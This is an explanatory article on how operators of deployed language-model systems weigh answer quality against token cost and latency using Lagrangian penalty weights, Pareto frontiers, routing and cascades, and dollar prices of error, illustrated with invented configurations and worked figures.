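# Lagrangian trade-offs between quality, token cost and latency in deployed AI systems

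## What is traded off when an AI system is put into service?

Each answer from an AI system in service costs the operator money and keeps the user waiting. A large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, tends to answer better when it is bigger, when it reasons for longer, or when several copies of it work on the same problem. All of these cost more, and most take longer, so the operator has to decide how much a better answer is worth. A common method scores each way of running the system as quality minus a weight times cost minus another weight times waiting time, and looks for the highest score. The trade-off is called Lagrangian after the 18th-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, whose method for optimising under constraints uses the same kind of sum.

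### Tokens and the bill

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long in English, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. It lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's models, at $4 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $20 per million output tokens, which it writes. Output costs more because the model processes a prompt in bulk but writes one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains.

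Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, even when the customer never sees them. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so 86% of the output charge is for hidden text.

Token costs add up differently for an agent, a model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a file search or a test run, reading the result and picking the next step. The software around the model resends the whole history each time it calls the model. If the first request has h tokens and each round adds a tokens, then n rounds send n·h + a·n(n−1)/2 input tokens in total, and the second term grows with the square of n. Providers reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging much less to reread it.

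Take an invented agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files, works for 40 rounds, adds 2,000 tokens to its history each round and writes 500 of them itself. At Anthropic's list prices, with a perfectly working cache, the bill comes to:

| Charge | Tokens | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing new text in the cache | 98,000 | $0.37 | $0.49 |
| Rereading cached text | 2,262,000 | $0.68 | $0.45 |
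| Output | 20,000 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| Total | 2,380,000 | $1.35 | $1.34 |

Without the cache, the same work on Opus 5.5 would cost $9.84.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found this pattern in real runs. They had agents built on eight models attempt 500 software problems four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task and 1,200 times as many as a coding chat, and input accounted for most of the gap. They broke down the spending of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that rereading cached text was the largest charge in every phase. Cached input has since become cheaper relative to output. An output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one on Sonnet 4, 100 times on Opus 5.5 and 200 times on the newer model in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Rereading may therefore no longer be the largest item,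 though input as a whole still makes up 70% of the Opus 5.5 bill above.

### Waiting time

Latency is the time a user waits, and engineers measure it at several points. Time to first token is the time from sending a request to receiving the first piece of the response, and it determines how responsive a chat window feels. With a reasoning model, that first piece may be reasoning rather than part of the answer, so Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* adds a time to first answer token, which includes the reasoning time. End-to-end time is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

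*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives the end-to-end time of a single call as the time to first token plus the number of output tokens divided by the model's writing speed. A model that starts after one second and writes 50 tokens a second needs 21 seconds for a 1,000-token reply. Input length affects only the first term, and usually not by much. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of eight agent applications on their own servers. When the servers were not overloaded, writing output took 60% to 98% of the time. Reading input took less than 23% in the application with the longest prompts and 4% on average in the others.

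An agent's cost depends mainly on how many tokens it reads, while the time it spends on model calls depends mainly on how many it writes. Shortening its history therefore saves money but little time, and shortening its reasoning mainly saves time.

Tools add waiting time, and how much depends on the application. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took between 13% and 48% of total time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), steps outside the model dominated the running time of half of the ten applications studied. A faster model will do little to speed up an agent that spends most of its time running test suites. Published speed figures can mislead here. Artificial Analysis, for example, leaves tool time out of its end-to-end measure.

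Average latency can hide slow requests. If 95 requests take 10 seconds and five take 200, the average is 19.5 seconds, which is not typical of either group. Engineers therefore report percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the time within which half of all requests finish, and the 95th and 99th percentiles show how slow the tail is. Measuring the tail takes many samples. In the working draft *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, Gaikwad (2026) calls for at least 1,000 before reporting a 99th percentile.

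Agent latency has a long tail. Wang and colleagues measured 95th percentiles of up to 6.6 times the median, mostly because some agents kept issuing calls without making progress. Two applications avoided this, one by capping the number of searches and the other by using a supervising agent to end stalled runs. The tail therefore depends partly on design, and an operator can shorten it without a faster model.

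Customers can also pay for speed. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, and Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of work that can wait.

### How quality gets a number

Cost and latency can be measured directly, but someone has to choose how to score quality. Where questions have known answers, the usual score is benchmark accuracy, the share that the system gets right. Code is scored with automated tests. Bai and colleagues, for example, used problems from real software projects, each with tests that the agent's fix has to pass. Reports, advice and conversation have no answer key, so operators either have another model (a judge model) grade the output against written criteria or collect ratings from users.

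Each of these scores is a proxy for the quality the operator cares about. A fix can pass all the tests and still be unreadable, or break something that no test covers. A judge model may give higher scores to long or confident answers. Ratings come only from the users who choose to give them, and a user can be happy with a wrong answer. The sample code supplied with AgentOpt, a tool from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, uses a simple rule that gives full marks whenever the expected text appears anywhere in the output, so an answer that mentions the right city only to reject it would count as correct.

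Two reasonable quality scores can also rank the same systems differently. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic reports both a rubric score, which measures output against set criteria, and an Elo rating, which generally comes from head-to-head comparisons. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 on the rubric by 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 leads on Elo by 1800 to 1785. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric but 189 points lower on Elo. Even before considering cost, an operator choosing between Opus 5.5 and Gemini would pick a different system depending on the score used.

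### What the operator can change

A configuration is one complete way of running the system. It includes the model, the effort level (a provider's setting for how much the model reasons), the prompts, the number of agents, and the rule for routing queries to models.

The choice of model usually has the largest effect on cost and quality. OpenAI priced output from the largest model in its GPT-6 family, Astra, at $50 per million tokens and output from the smallest, Luna, at 50 cents. Columbia DAPLab compared nine models on several benchmarks and found cheap combinations that came close to the most expensive one. On a test of function calling, Anthropic's Opus scored 72% at a cost of $60.78, and the open model Qwen3 Next scored 71% for $1.87. On a mathematics test, a cheap pair cut the cost 118-fold and scored 94.0%, against about 98.5% for the expensive option. The group puts both mathematics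 scores in the same accuracy band, but the cheap pair made about four times as many mistakes, so the two are not equivalent for an operator who bears the cost of mistakes.

The number of agents comes next, at least for cost. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents in Claude Code, its coding tool, use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the agents plan before they act. Effort levels also matter because they add or remove reasoning tokens.

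Prompts sometimes have a large effect on token cost. In the experiments in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a more careful specification substantially cut token spending on some coding tasks. Small details in a prompt can also prevent caching, which works only on text that is identical from the beginning. One research agent that Wang and colleagues tested puts a changing timestamp at the start of its instructions, which kept cache reuse below 1%. Removing the timestamp raised reuse to around 30%.

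The parts of a configuration also interact, so it is risky to pick the best of each separately. On a question-answering test, Columbia DAPLab used one model to plan and another to search and answer. Opus in both roles scored about 73%. With Ministral 3 8B, the smallest and cheapest model in the set, as the planner and Opus as the solver, the score was 74.8%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the group saw a mechanism behind it. As planner, Opus tended to answer the question itself and skip the search tools, whereas Ministral passed the question to the solver.

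### Operating points and the frontier

An operator chooses a system's configuration, but the resulting cost, latency and quality vary considerably from run to run. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed 30-fold between runs. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence for a spending cap than it looks, because runs that go wrong tend to become long as a result.

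Given this scatter, only averages over many tasks are worth comparing. The operating point of a configuration is the quality, cost and latency that it delivers on average. Here are four invented ones:

| Configuration | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cents | 70% | 5 s |
| B | 10 cents | 82% | 20 s |
| C | 40 cents | 88% | 60 s |
| D | 30 cents | 80% | 8 s |

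On a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and the share of tasks solved on the vertical axis, A sits at the lower left. B is a little to the right and much higher, and C is far to the right but only slightly higher than B, so a line through the three climbs steeply and then flattens. D lies below the line. B solves more tasks than D for a third of the money, so an operator who looks only at cost and quality has no reason to choose D. A, B and C make up the Pareto frontier, the set of operating points that nobody can improve on one measure without losing on another.

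D joins the frontier once latency is counted as the third measure. It answers in 8 seconds, while B takes 20, and no other configuration is both as fast and as accurate.

Real systems can fall far below the frontier, where improving one measure means worsening another. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 used the most tokens of the eight models and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined strong accuracy with low token use. A system in Kimi-K2's position can improve without a trade-off.

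### Two ways to state the problem

Write x for a configuration and Q(x), C(x) and L(x) for its average quality, cost and latency. An operator with fixed limits can state the problem as a budget:

maximise Q(x), subject to C(x) ≤ B and L(x) ≤ T,

where B is the most the operator will spend per task and T the longest average wait. The alternative is a scalarised reward, a single number that charges for cost and delay:

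maximise R(x) = Q(x) − λ_C·C(x) − λ_L·L(x).

The two lambdas are penalty weights that set how much quality the operator would give up to save a dollar and to save a second. Together they determine a point on the frontier.

An operator using a budget needs limits, which a finance department or a contract may already have set, while the weighted sum requires exchange rates, which few organisations have written down. Under a budget, a configuration gains nothing from being cheaper than B, but the weighted sum rewards every cent saved and will accept lower quality if the saving is large enough. Some operators limit this loss by setting a minimum quality.

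The weighted sum has the practical advantage that software can score each request by itself as it arrives, because the average of the rewards on individual requests equals the reward computed from the averages. A limit on the 95th percentile of latency cannot be checked one request at a time, since whether a slow request breaks it depends on how long all the others took. An operator who worries mainly about the slowest requests will therefore usually find it easier to set a latency budget.

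## How does a penalty weight choose one configuration out of many?

Budgets and weighted sums are closely linked. Whichever configuration scores highest on a weighted sum is also the best choice for some budget. The reverse is not always true: a configuration can be the best choice for a budget and still never score highest, whatever the weights. Four new invented configurations show both:

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
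|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $0.01 | 5 s |
| B | 80% | $0.03 | 10 s |
| C | 82% | $0.10 | 20 s |
| D | 90% | $0.20 | 60 s |

All four are on the frontier, because every step down the table gains accuracy but costs more money and time.

### From two budgets to one sum

The budget version of the problem is to maximise Q(x) while keeping C(x) within a limit b and L(x) within a limit t. The limits are in lower case here to keep them apart from the configurations. Lagrange's method moves the limits into the objective. It multiplies the unused part of each budget by a weight, which must be zero or positive, and adds the result to the quality:

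G(x) = Q(x) + λ_C·(b − C(x)) + λ_L·(t − L(x)).

This function is the Lagrangian. A configuration that stays under a limit now earns a bonus and one that exceeds it pays a penalty, but nothing rules out exceeding it. Multiplying out the brackets gives

G(x) = Q(x) − λ_C·C(x) − λ_L·L(x) + λ_C·b + λ_L·t.

Once the weights are fixed, the last two terms are the same for every configuration, so they cannot affect the ranking. The remaining terms form the scalarised reward, which the operator can maximise without checking either limit.

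The operator chooses the weights so that the configuration meets the limits. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, compares the weight to a knob. Raising the weight makes the best configuration cheaper, and the operator keeps raising it until spending matches the budget.

### Everett's theorem

Hugh Everett published the result that justifies this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). If a configuration has the highest reward at some pair of weights, then every configuration with higher quality costs more or takes longer.

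The proof takes a few lines. Since x* has the highest reward, every other configuration x satisfies

Q(x) − λ_C·C(x) − λ_L·L(x) ≤ Q(x*) − λ_C·C(x*) − λ_L·L(x*).

Moving the penalties to the right-hand side gives

Q(x) ≤ Q(x*) + λ_C·(C(x) − C(x*)) + λ_L·(L(x) − L(x*)).

If x costs no more than x* and takes no longer, both brackets are zero or negative. The weights are not negative, so Q(x) ≤ Q(x*).

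The theorem does not depend on calculus or on the shape of the three functions, so it applies to a short list of separate configurations as well as to a smooth curve. This is useful because a system uses a particular model and a whole number of agents.

Suppose that the weight on latency is zero and the weight on cost is 1 per dollar. The rewards are then 0.69 for A, 0.77 for B, 0.72 for C and 0.70 for D. B has the highest reward, so by the theorem it is the best choice for an operator who can spend 3 cents and wait 10 seconds per task. It may not be the best choice for a larger budget, because an operator with 10 cents and 20 seconds per task could use C, which solves more tasks.

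*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) added the exception that money or time may be left over if its weight is zero. With both weights at zero, D is chosen because it has the highest quality, and it is the best choice for every budget of at least 20 cents and 60 seconds.

Everett called his method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may find none. *Letters to the Editor* (1965), a reply in the same journal, disputed the label with simple cases in which every weight has an immediate solution, but there is no visible way to combine these solutions into even an approximate answer to the original problem. The proof above supports Everett's narrow claim, but the objection matters in practice because an operator usually starts with a budget and has to find the weight.

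### The price at which each configuration wins

Weights are easier to interpret in dollars. Dividing every reward by λ_C leaves the ranking unchanged and gives

(1/λ_C)·Q(x) − C(x) − (λ_L/λ_C)·L(x).

When quality is the share of tasks solved, 1/λ_C is the price of error, the dollars an operator would pay to avoid one wrong answer. Similarly, λ_L/λ_C is the price of latency, the dollars an operator would pay to save one second of waiting. Operators can base these prices on their own business.

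Over 100 tasks, configuration B costs $2 more than configuration A and makes 10 fewer errors, so each avoided error costs $0.20. If latency has no price, B is the better choice when an error costs the operator more than $0.20. B also takes 500 seconds longer. At a latency price of $0.01 per second, that adds $5 and raises the threshold to $0.70 per error.

| Move | Extra cost per 100 tasks | Errors avoided | Price per error avoided, waiting free | Price per error avoided, waiting at $0.01 per second |
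|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $2 | 10 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| B to D | $17 | 10 | $1.70 | $6.70 |
| B to C | $7 | 2 | $3.50 | $8.50 |
| C to D | $10 | 8 | $1.25 | $6.25 |

If waiting is free, A is the best choice when the price of an error is below $0.20, B when it is between $0.20 and $1.70, and D when it is higher. Pricing waiting time at one cent per second raises the threshold for D by $5, to $6.70, because D makes users wait 50 seconds longer than B. Most of the threshold now comes from waiting time, so even if D cost no more than B, it would be the best choice only when the price of an error is above $5.

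### Slopes and shadow prices

If latency is left out, each configuration can be plotted as a point with cost C on the horizontal axis and quality Q on the vertical axis. Points with the same reward R lie on the line Q = R + λ·C, which has slope λ and meets the vertical axis at R, so a higher line means a higher reward. The chosen configuration is the first point that a line of slope λ touches as it slides down from above all the points.

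On a smooth frontier, the line is tangent at the point where the frontier's slope equals λ. When the configurations are separate points, the line touches at a corner instead. A line with any slope between 0.59 and 5 percentage points per cent touches B first, which corresponds to prices of error from $1.70 down to $0.20. Because this range is wide, a roughly set weight will often select the same configuration as an exact one.

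The slope can also be read as a shadow price, the quality gained by loosening a budget by one unit. At the optimum, this price equals the penalty weight λ. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* derives this by differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to the budget b. A slightly larger budget shifts the best configuration slightly, but the shift has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian because the configuration already maximized it. That leaves only the term λ·b, which grows by λ for each extra unit of b. If the limit does not bind, an extra unit adds no quality and the shadow price is zero.

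With four separate configurations, the best quality for a given budget rises in steps. It stays at 82% from 10 cents up to just under 20 cents, then jumps to 90%. An extra cent adds nothing at 12 cents but 8 points at 19 cents, so no single exchange rate between cents and quality holds at every budget. According to the appendix, the method works at a particular budget in a maximisation problem exactly when some line touches the best-quality curve at that budget and lies on or above the curve everywhere else.

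### The configuration that never wins

No such line exists for C. With free waiting, C beats B only when an error costs more than $3.50, but D already beats C from $1.25. Pricing latency does not help. At a price of p dollars per second, C needs an error price above 3.50 + 500p to beat B and below 1.25 + 500p to beat D. The two conditions are $2.25 apart at every value of p. (If money were free and only time counted, C could at best tie with B and D.)

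Yet C is on the frontier, and it is the best single configuration for any budget between 10 and 20 cents per task.

The geometry explains why. The convex hull of the four points on the cost-quality plot is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Its upper edge runs from A to B and straight on to D, and at 10 cents it passes through 84.1%, which is 2.1 points above C. A straight line coming down from above always meets the hull's edge before it reaches C. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard terms, in which frontier points that some weighted sum can find are supported and the others, such as C, are unsupported. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a 1968 letter on yes-or-no investment choices, gave an early result of this kind, showing that the multipliers can produce an optimal solution if and only if that solution is a corner of the convex set.

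For any weight, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the quality that a budget can buy. For a 10-cent budget, the tightest such bound is 84.1%, while the best single configuration reaches 82%. This 2.1-point difference is called the duality gap.

The same limit affects tools that search for good configurations. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assigning models to the roles in a team of agents. In a simplified analysis without uncertainty, the quality-seeking part of the method ranks assignments by quality minus a weight times cost, and it lowers the weight as the search goes on. That analysis does not cover unsupported points, and the researchers do not guarantee that the method finds the whole frontier.

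How much a missed point matters depends on the measure. One of their scores is the area of the plot that the true frontier dominates and the recommended points do not. Such a score adds up the quality lost at every possible cost, so a gap over a narrow range of costs barely changes it. In the four-configuration example, leaving out C would shrink the dominated area by only 1.2%, but an operator with a 10-cent limit on every task would lose 2 points of accuracy. Gaps will probably matter less in a long list of configurations, where a weighted sum is more likely to find a close substitute for any point it misses.

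### Sweeping the weight

Operators often have no particular weight in mind, so they try many and plot the best configuration for each to see the available trade-offs. Das and Dennis (1997) described two problems with this method in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*.

Sweeping the penalty weight reaches every part of the frontier only if the frontier is convex. "Convex" here assumes objectives that are minimised. On a plot of quality against cost, it means that the curve must flatten steadily, so that each extra cent buys no more quality than the cent before. The frontier fails this condition at C, where an extra cent buys 0.29 points from B to C but 0.8 from C to D, so no penalty weight selects C.

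The other problem is that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced points, even on a convex frontier, because a weight corresponds to a slope of the curve, not a position along it. Suppose the operator in the example, with waiting priced at zero, tries 100 prices of error from $0.10 to $10.00 in steps of 10 cents. D is chosen at 83 of them, B at 14 and A at one, with two ties. If the operator instead spaces the weight λ_C evenly from 0 to 10 per dollar, D is chosen across only 6% of the range and A across half of it. These shares depend on the spacing, so they do not show which configuration is better.

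A finer sweep of the weight does not find C either. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reached that conclusion in engineering design, where software decides how to distribute material in a part. It recommends evenly spaced weights only for convex frontiers or for a first look. It also found non-convex frontiers made of several convex pieces. The same could easily happen with AI systems. Two models of different sizes may each show steadily diminishing returns as they reason for longer, but their combined curve can have a dent where the operator would switch between them.

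Jumps also cause trouble in daily operation. As the price of error rises past $1.70, the cost per task goes from 3 to 20 cents and the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, with nothing in between. Small changes can therefore have large effects on the bill. Suppose the price of D falls from 20 to 18 cents. D then becomes a better choice than B above $1.50 instead of $1.70, so an operator whose price of error is $1.60 should switch, and a 10% price cut multiplies that operator's bill by six. The switch is correct if the $1.60 is right, but if it was a guess, the true figure may be below $1.50, where B is still the better choice.

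### Mixing configurations

An operator can average 10 cents per task and do better than C by sending 59% of queries to B and 41% to D at random. The average accuracy is then 84.1%, which puts this mixture on the hull's edge directly above C.

This mix averages 30.6 seconds, against 20 for C, so it is not better on every measure. Sending only 20% of queries to D matches C's averages of 82% and 20 seconds, at 6.4 cents instead of 10. C therefore has no advantage on averages once mixing is allowed.

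Some published frontiers assume that configurations can be mixed. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) requires the frontier to be convex, on the grounds that any combination of two neighbouring agents should also lie on it. C would not appear on such a plot, so a reader with a fixed limit per task would not see it as an option.

Meeting a budget often requires splitting queries among configurations. Brooks and Geoffrion showed that a linear program over the listed configurations finds both the best mix and the penalty weights, and that the mix never needs more configurations than the number of budgets plus one. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), a paper on sensor networks, tightened this bound by counting only the budgets that bind. With limits of 10 cents and 25 seconds, the best mix sends 30% of queries to D and the rest to B, solves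 83%, and costs 8.1 cents. Only the time limit binds, so two configurations are enough and the shadow price of money is zero. The same need to mix arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner with constraints may need to randomise, whereas fixed rules can always do as well when there are no constraints.

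Mixing configurations at random is crude, because queries differ. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) derived the best rule for a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models. The router picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times estimated cost. If several models tie, it chooses at random between the cheapest and the most expensive of them, with odds that use up the budget exactly. In their example, two models cost 0.9 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 on general queries. The models tie at λ = 1, and the router sends 70% of these queries to the cheaper one. A router that never randomises can only come close to this optimum.

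Exact ties should be rare when the expected gain varies from query to query. The jumps also shrink, because a slightly lower weight moves only a few more queries to the expensive model. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) proved that, under a mild regularity condition, the best router for a budget minimises the chance of error plus λ times cost on each query. *SeqRoute* (2026), a router for multi-step sessions, applies the weight only when it picks a model, so an operator can sweep the weight without retraining. This sweep traces the convex hull of the frontier.

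### What a mix means for one user

The averages of 84.1% accuracy and 30.6 seconds describe the 59/41 mix as a whole, not any single query. Most users get B's answer in 10 seconds, and the rest wait a minute for D's. The median wait is 10 seconds, better than C's 20, but the 95th percentile is 60 seconds, three times C's. If a contract requires an answer within 30 seconds, or if no single task may cost more than 10 cents, the mix breaks the limit on 41% of queries and C is the best choice available.

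Whether a mix is acceptable also depends on the number of queries. Over 10,000 queries, the average cost of the mix will almost certainly be within half a cent of 10 cents, and a customer who sends thousands of queries will see close to the average quality. Someone who asks one important question gets the quality of whichever configuration is drawn at random. Brooks and Geoffrion similarly held that if mixed strategies have a "legitimate and acceptable" interpretation, the operator should have stated the problem in terms of averages from the start.

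### When every frontier point has a weight

In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which every point on the frontier can be reached with some penalty weight. They study a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a rule based on its confidence decides whether to pass the query to an expensive one.

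Each possible rule has an expected error and an expected cost, which together make a point on a plot. If the operator may choose between two rules at random, every point on the line segment between their points becomes available, so the set of achievable points is convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every boundary point of a convex set lies on a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat surface) with the whole set on one side. For every rule on the frontier, the slope of this line gives a weight λ ≥ 0 at which the rule minimises cost plus λ times error. Because λ multiplies error instead of cost here, it is the extra cost worth accepting to reduce expected error by one unit.

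For a given λ, the best rule is to keep the cheap model's answer if its chance of being wrong exceeds the expensive model's by no more than c/λ, where c is the cost of the expensive call. If that call costs 20 cents and λ prices an error at $2, the operator should accept the cheap answer unless it is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be wrong.

The result depends on several conditions:

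- Cost and error are expected values, so it gives no guarantee about a single query or a slow tail.
- The operator must be allowed to randomise. Without that, the set of achievable points can have dents and C's problem returns.
- There are two models in a fixed order.
- The expensive model's errors are independent of the cheap model's answer and confidence.
- For the rule to reduce to a cut-off on the confidence score, higher confidence must never mean more errors.

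Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. A question that confuses a small model is often hard for a large one too, so the large model will do worse than its average on the queries it receives, and a rule that uses the average will pass on too many. The final theorem also has a gap. It identifies every frontier rule with a fixed accept-or-pass rule, which fails when many queries tie exactly, because the best rule may then have to randomise among them. The paper's proof allows for this exception by setting ties aside.

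In the proof, one coin toss chooses the configuration for the whole service. This gives the right expected values, but with the mix of B and D, either every task would cost 3 cents or every task would cost 20. An operator who wants the average cost to be close to 10 cents has to toss the coin separately for each task.

The researchers also tested their cut-offs on open models. A cascade from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one matched the larger model's 90% accuracy on classifying film reviews with 82% fewer arithmetic operations. At equal accuracy, the reduction was 68% on classifying emotions in tweets and only 16% on sorting news by topic. On detecting fake news, the cascade used 46% fewer operations, but accuracy fell from 90% to 88%, while an earlier method, FrugalGPT, kept the 90% with 45% fewer. The theory gives the best rule when the error rates are known,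 but the operator has to estimate them from a sample, so the resulting cut-off may not beat every rival on new data.

### Reaching an unsupported configuration

The simplest option for an operator who wants C but cannot mix configurations is to go back to the budget, discard every configuration over the limit and take the best of the rest. This works well for a short list but is harder for a large search, where the operator may set a limit that no configuration can meet.

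Another option is to change the form of the penalty. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives an example in which the method fails when the constraint is √x = 2 but works when it is x² = 16, although both mean x = 4. Here, if the reward subtracts 15 times the cube of the cost in dollars, B scores 0.800, C 0.805 and D 0.780, so C wins. However, the weight can no longer be read in dollars per error. Software also can't score requests one by one, because the average of the cubes differs from the cube of the average.

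The weighted Tchebycheff method replaces the sum with a maximum. The operator picks an ideal point, calculates how far each configuration falls short of it on each measure, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and chooses the configuration whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 90% accuracy at 1 cent, and each extra cent counts as much as 0.6 points of accuracy, the largest weighted shortfalls are 20 for A, 10 for B, 8 for C and 11.4 for D, so the operator chooses C. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this method to improve the software around an agent, because it can find solutions on non-convex parts of the frontier. That advantage hardly mattered on its benchmarks. One frontier held only two candidates in the early rounds, and by the last round a single candidate was best on both objectives.

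### Measurement error

All these calculations treat the points as known, but operators estimate them from test runs. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analysed 58,197 records of agents attempting tasks on seven benchmarks. Of the 35 steps from one frontier point to the next, 27 were too small to confirm with these data. On a benchmark of software problems, a run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $170.78, but there were too few tasks to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

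Uncertainty of this size makes the choice of configuration uncertain too. Suppose the operator tested B and D on 100 separate tasks each and measured 80% and 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the price of error at which D becomes a better choice than B could be anywhere from $0.86 to $85. Testing both on the same tasks would usually narrow this range, as would using more tasks.

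C's status is equally uncertain. Even after 500 tasks, a measured accuracy of 82% has a standard error of 1.7 points, and C would need only 84.1% to reach the line from B to D. Sampling error may therefore make a reachable configuration appear unreachable, or make a weight select a configuration that it otherwise would not.

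## How should the penalty weights be set?

Better measurements show where each configuration lies on the frontier, but not how much an error or a second of waiting matters. The operator can estimate both in dollars, infer them from what people already pay for accuracy and speed, or try many weights and pick a point by eye. With any of these methods, how long a weight stays valid depends on its unit.

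### Units that do not carry over

Tokens are the easiest cost to count, so a reward might subtract 0.01 of accuracy for every 1,000 output tokens. OpenAI charged $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol under a promotion that ran until at least 21 November 2026. At that price 1,000 tokens cost 2 cents, so the reward equates one percentage point of accuracy with 2 cents, which sets the price of an error at $2. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million, according to Puter's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026). An operator who switches models and keeps the same weight halves the price of an error to $1, although a wrong answer does as much damage as before.

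Counting tokens also gives them all equal weight, though their prices differ. In the invented 40-round agent session on Opus 5.5, rereading cached text made up 95% of the tokens but only a third of the bill. The agent's output was under 1% of the tokens but cost almost as much as the rereading. Models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A post on DEV Community reports that Claude Fable 5 uses roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than Claude models before Opus 4.7, so a per-token penalty tuned on one of those older models would penalize Fable 5 more for identical answers.

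Normalising cost causes a subtler problem, because adding a candidate can change how the others rank. Suppose one model solves 85% of tasks at 4 cents each and another solves 92% at 14 cents. The operator divides each cost by that of the most expensive candidate, multiplies the result by 0.14 and subtracts it from the solve rate. The cheap model scores 0.81 and the better one 0.78, so the cheap one wins. The operator then adds a third candidate, which solves 93% at $1.40. It scores only 0.79, but its cost becomes the new divisor, which raises the other two scores to 0.846 and 0.906. The 92% model now wins, and the operator has unintentionally raised the implied price of an error from $1 to $10.

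Weights in dollars avoid both problems, because the operator can update the token prices without changing the price of an error. However, a price per wrong answer applies to accuracy on the operator's own tasks and has no obvious meaning for a rubric score or an Elo rating.

### A reward in dollars

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express every term in dollars. Each query earns the reward

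r = −(C + P_L·L + P_E·E + P_A·A),

where C is the query's cost and L its latency. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the system declines to answer. P_L, P_E and P_A are the prices of latency, error and abstention. The reward is a sum of losses, so the best configuration is the one that loses least on average. Without abstention, it ranks configurations exactly as the earlier scalarised reward does, with P_E equal to 1/λ_C and P_L equal to λ_L/λ_C.

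The prices are based on the economic idea of indifference. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error as the lowest sum d at which the organisation running the system would be indifferent between suffering an error and receiving d dollars. This is best read as meaning that d dollars would exactly compensate for the error, since the literal wording makes an error as desirable as a payment of d dollars. That reading also fits their other definition, the amount the organisation would pay to avoid an error.

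The cost of abstaining matters when a person can take over. If passing a query to an expert costs $5 and an error costs $333, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1.5%, ignoring the small cost of the model's own answer.

Different businesses will set very different prices. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a hospital using a model to take medical notes might price an error above $100 and a minute of waiting at $1. For a shop's search engine, an error might cost only $1, but every extra tenth of a second of delay drives customers away.

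### Estimating the price of an error

An operator can estimate the price of an error by multiplying the cost of each consequence by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a wrong reply from a support assistant leads to a $5 phone call 30% of the time and, 1% of the time, loses a customer worth $200. The price of an error is then $1.50 + $2.00 = $3.50.

Zellinger and Thomson work through a harder case, medical diagnosis, using data on malpractice lawsuits. Their price of error is the average cost of a lawsuit multiplied by the probability that an error leads to one. Nobody records that probability directly, so they obtain it with Bayes' theorem:

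P(lawsuit | error) = P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error).

They estimate the four inputs as follows:

- A lawsuit costs $500,000, rounded up from a mean payout of $485,348.
- Two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error.
- A doctor faces a claim in 7.4% of years, or once every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The starting point is an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year, which they lower because people may receive several diagnoses a year.

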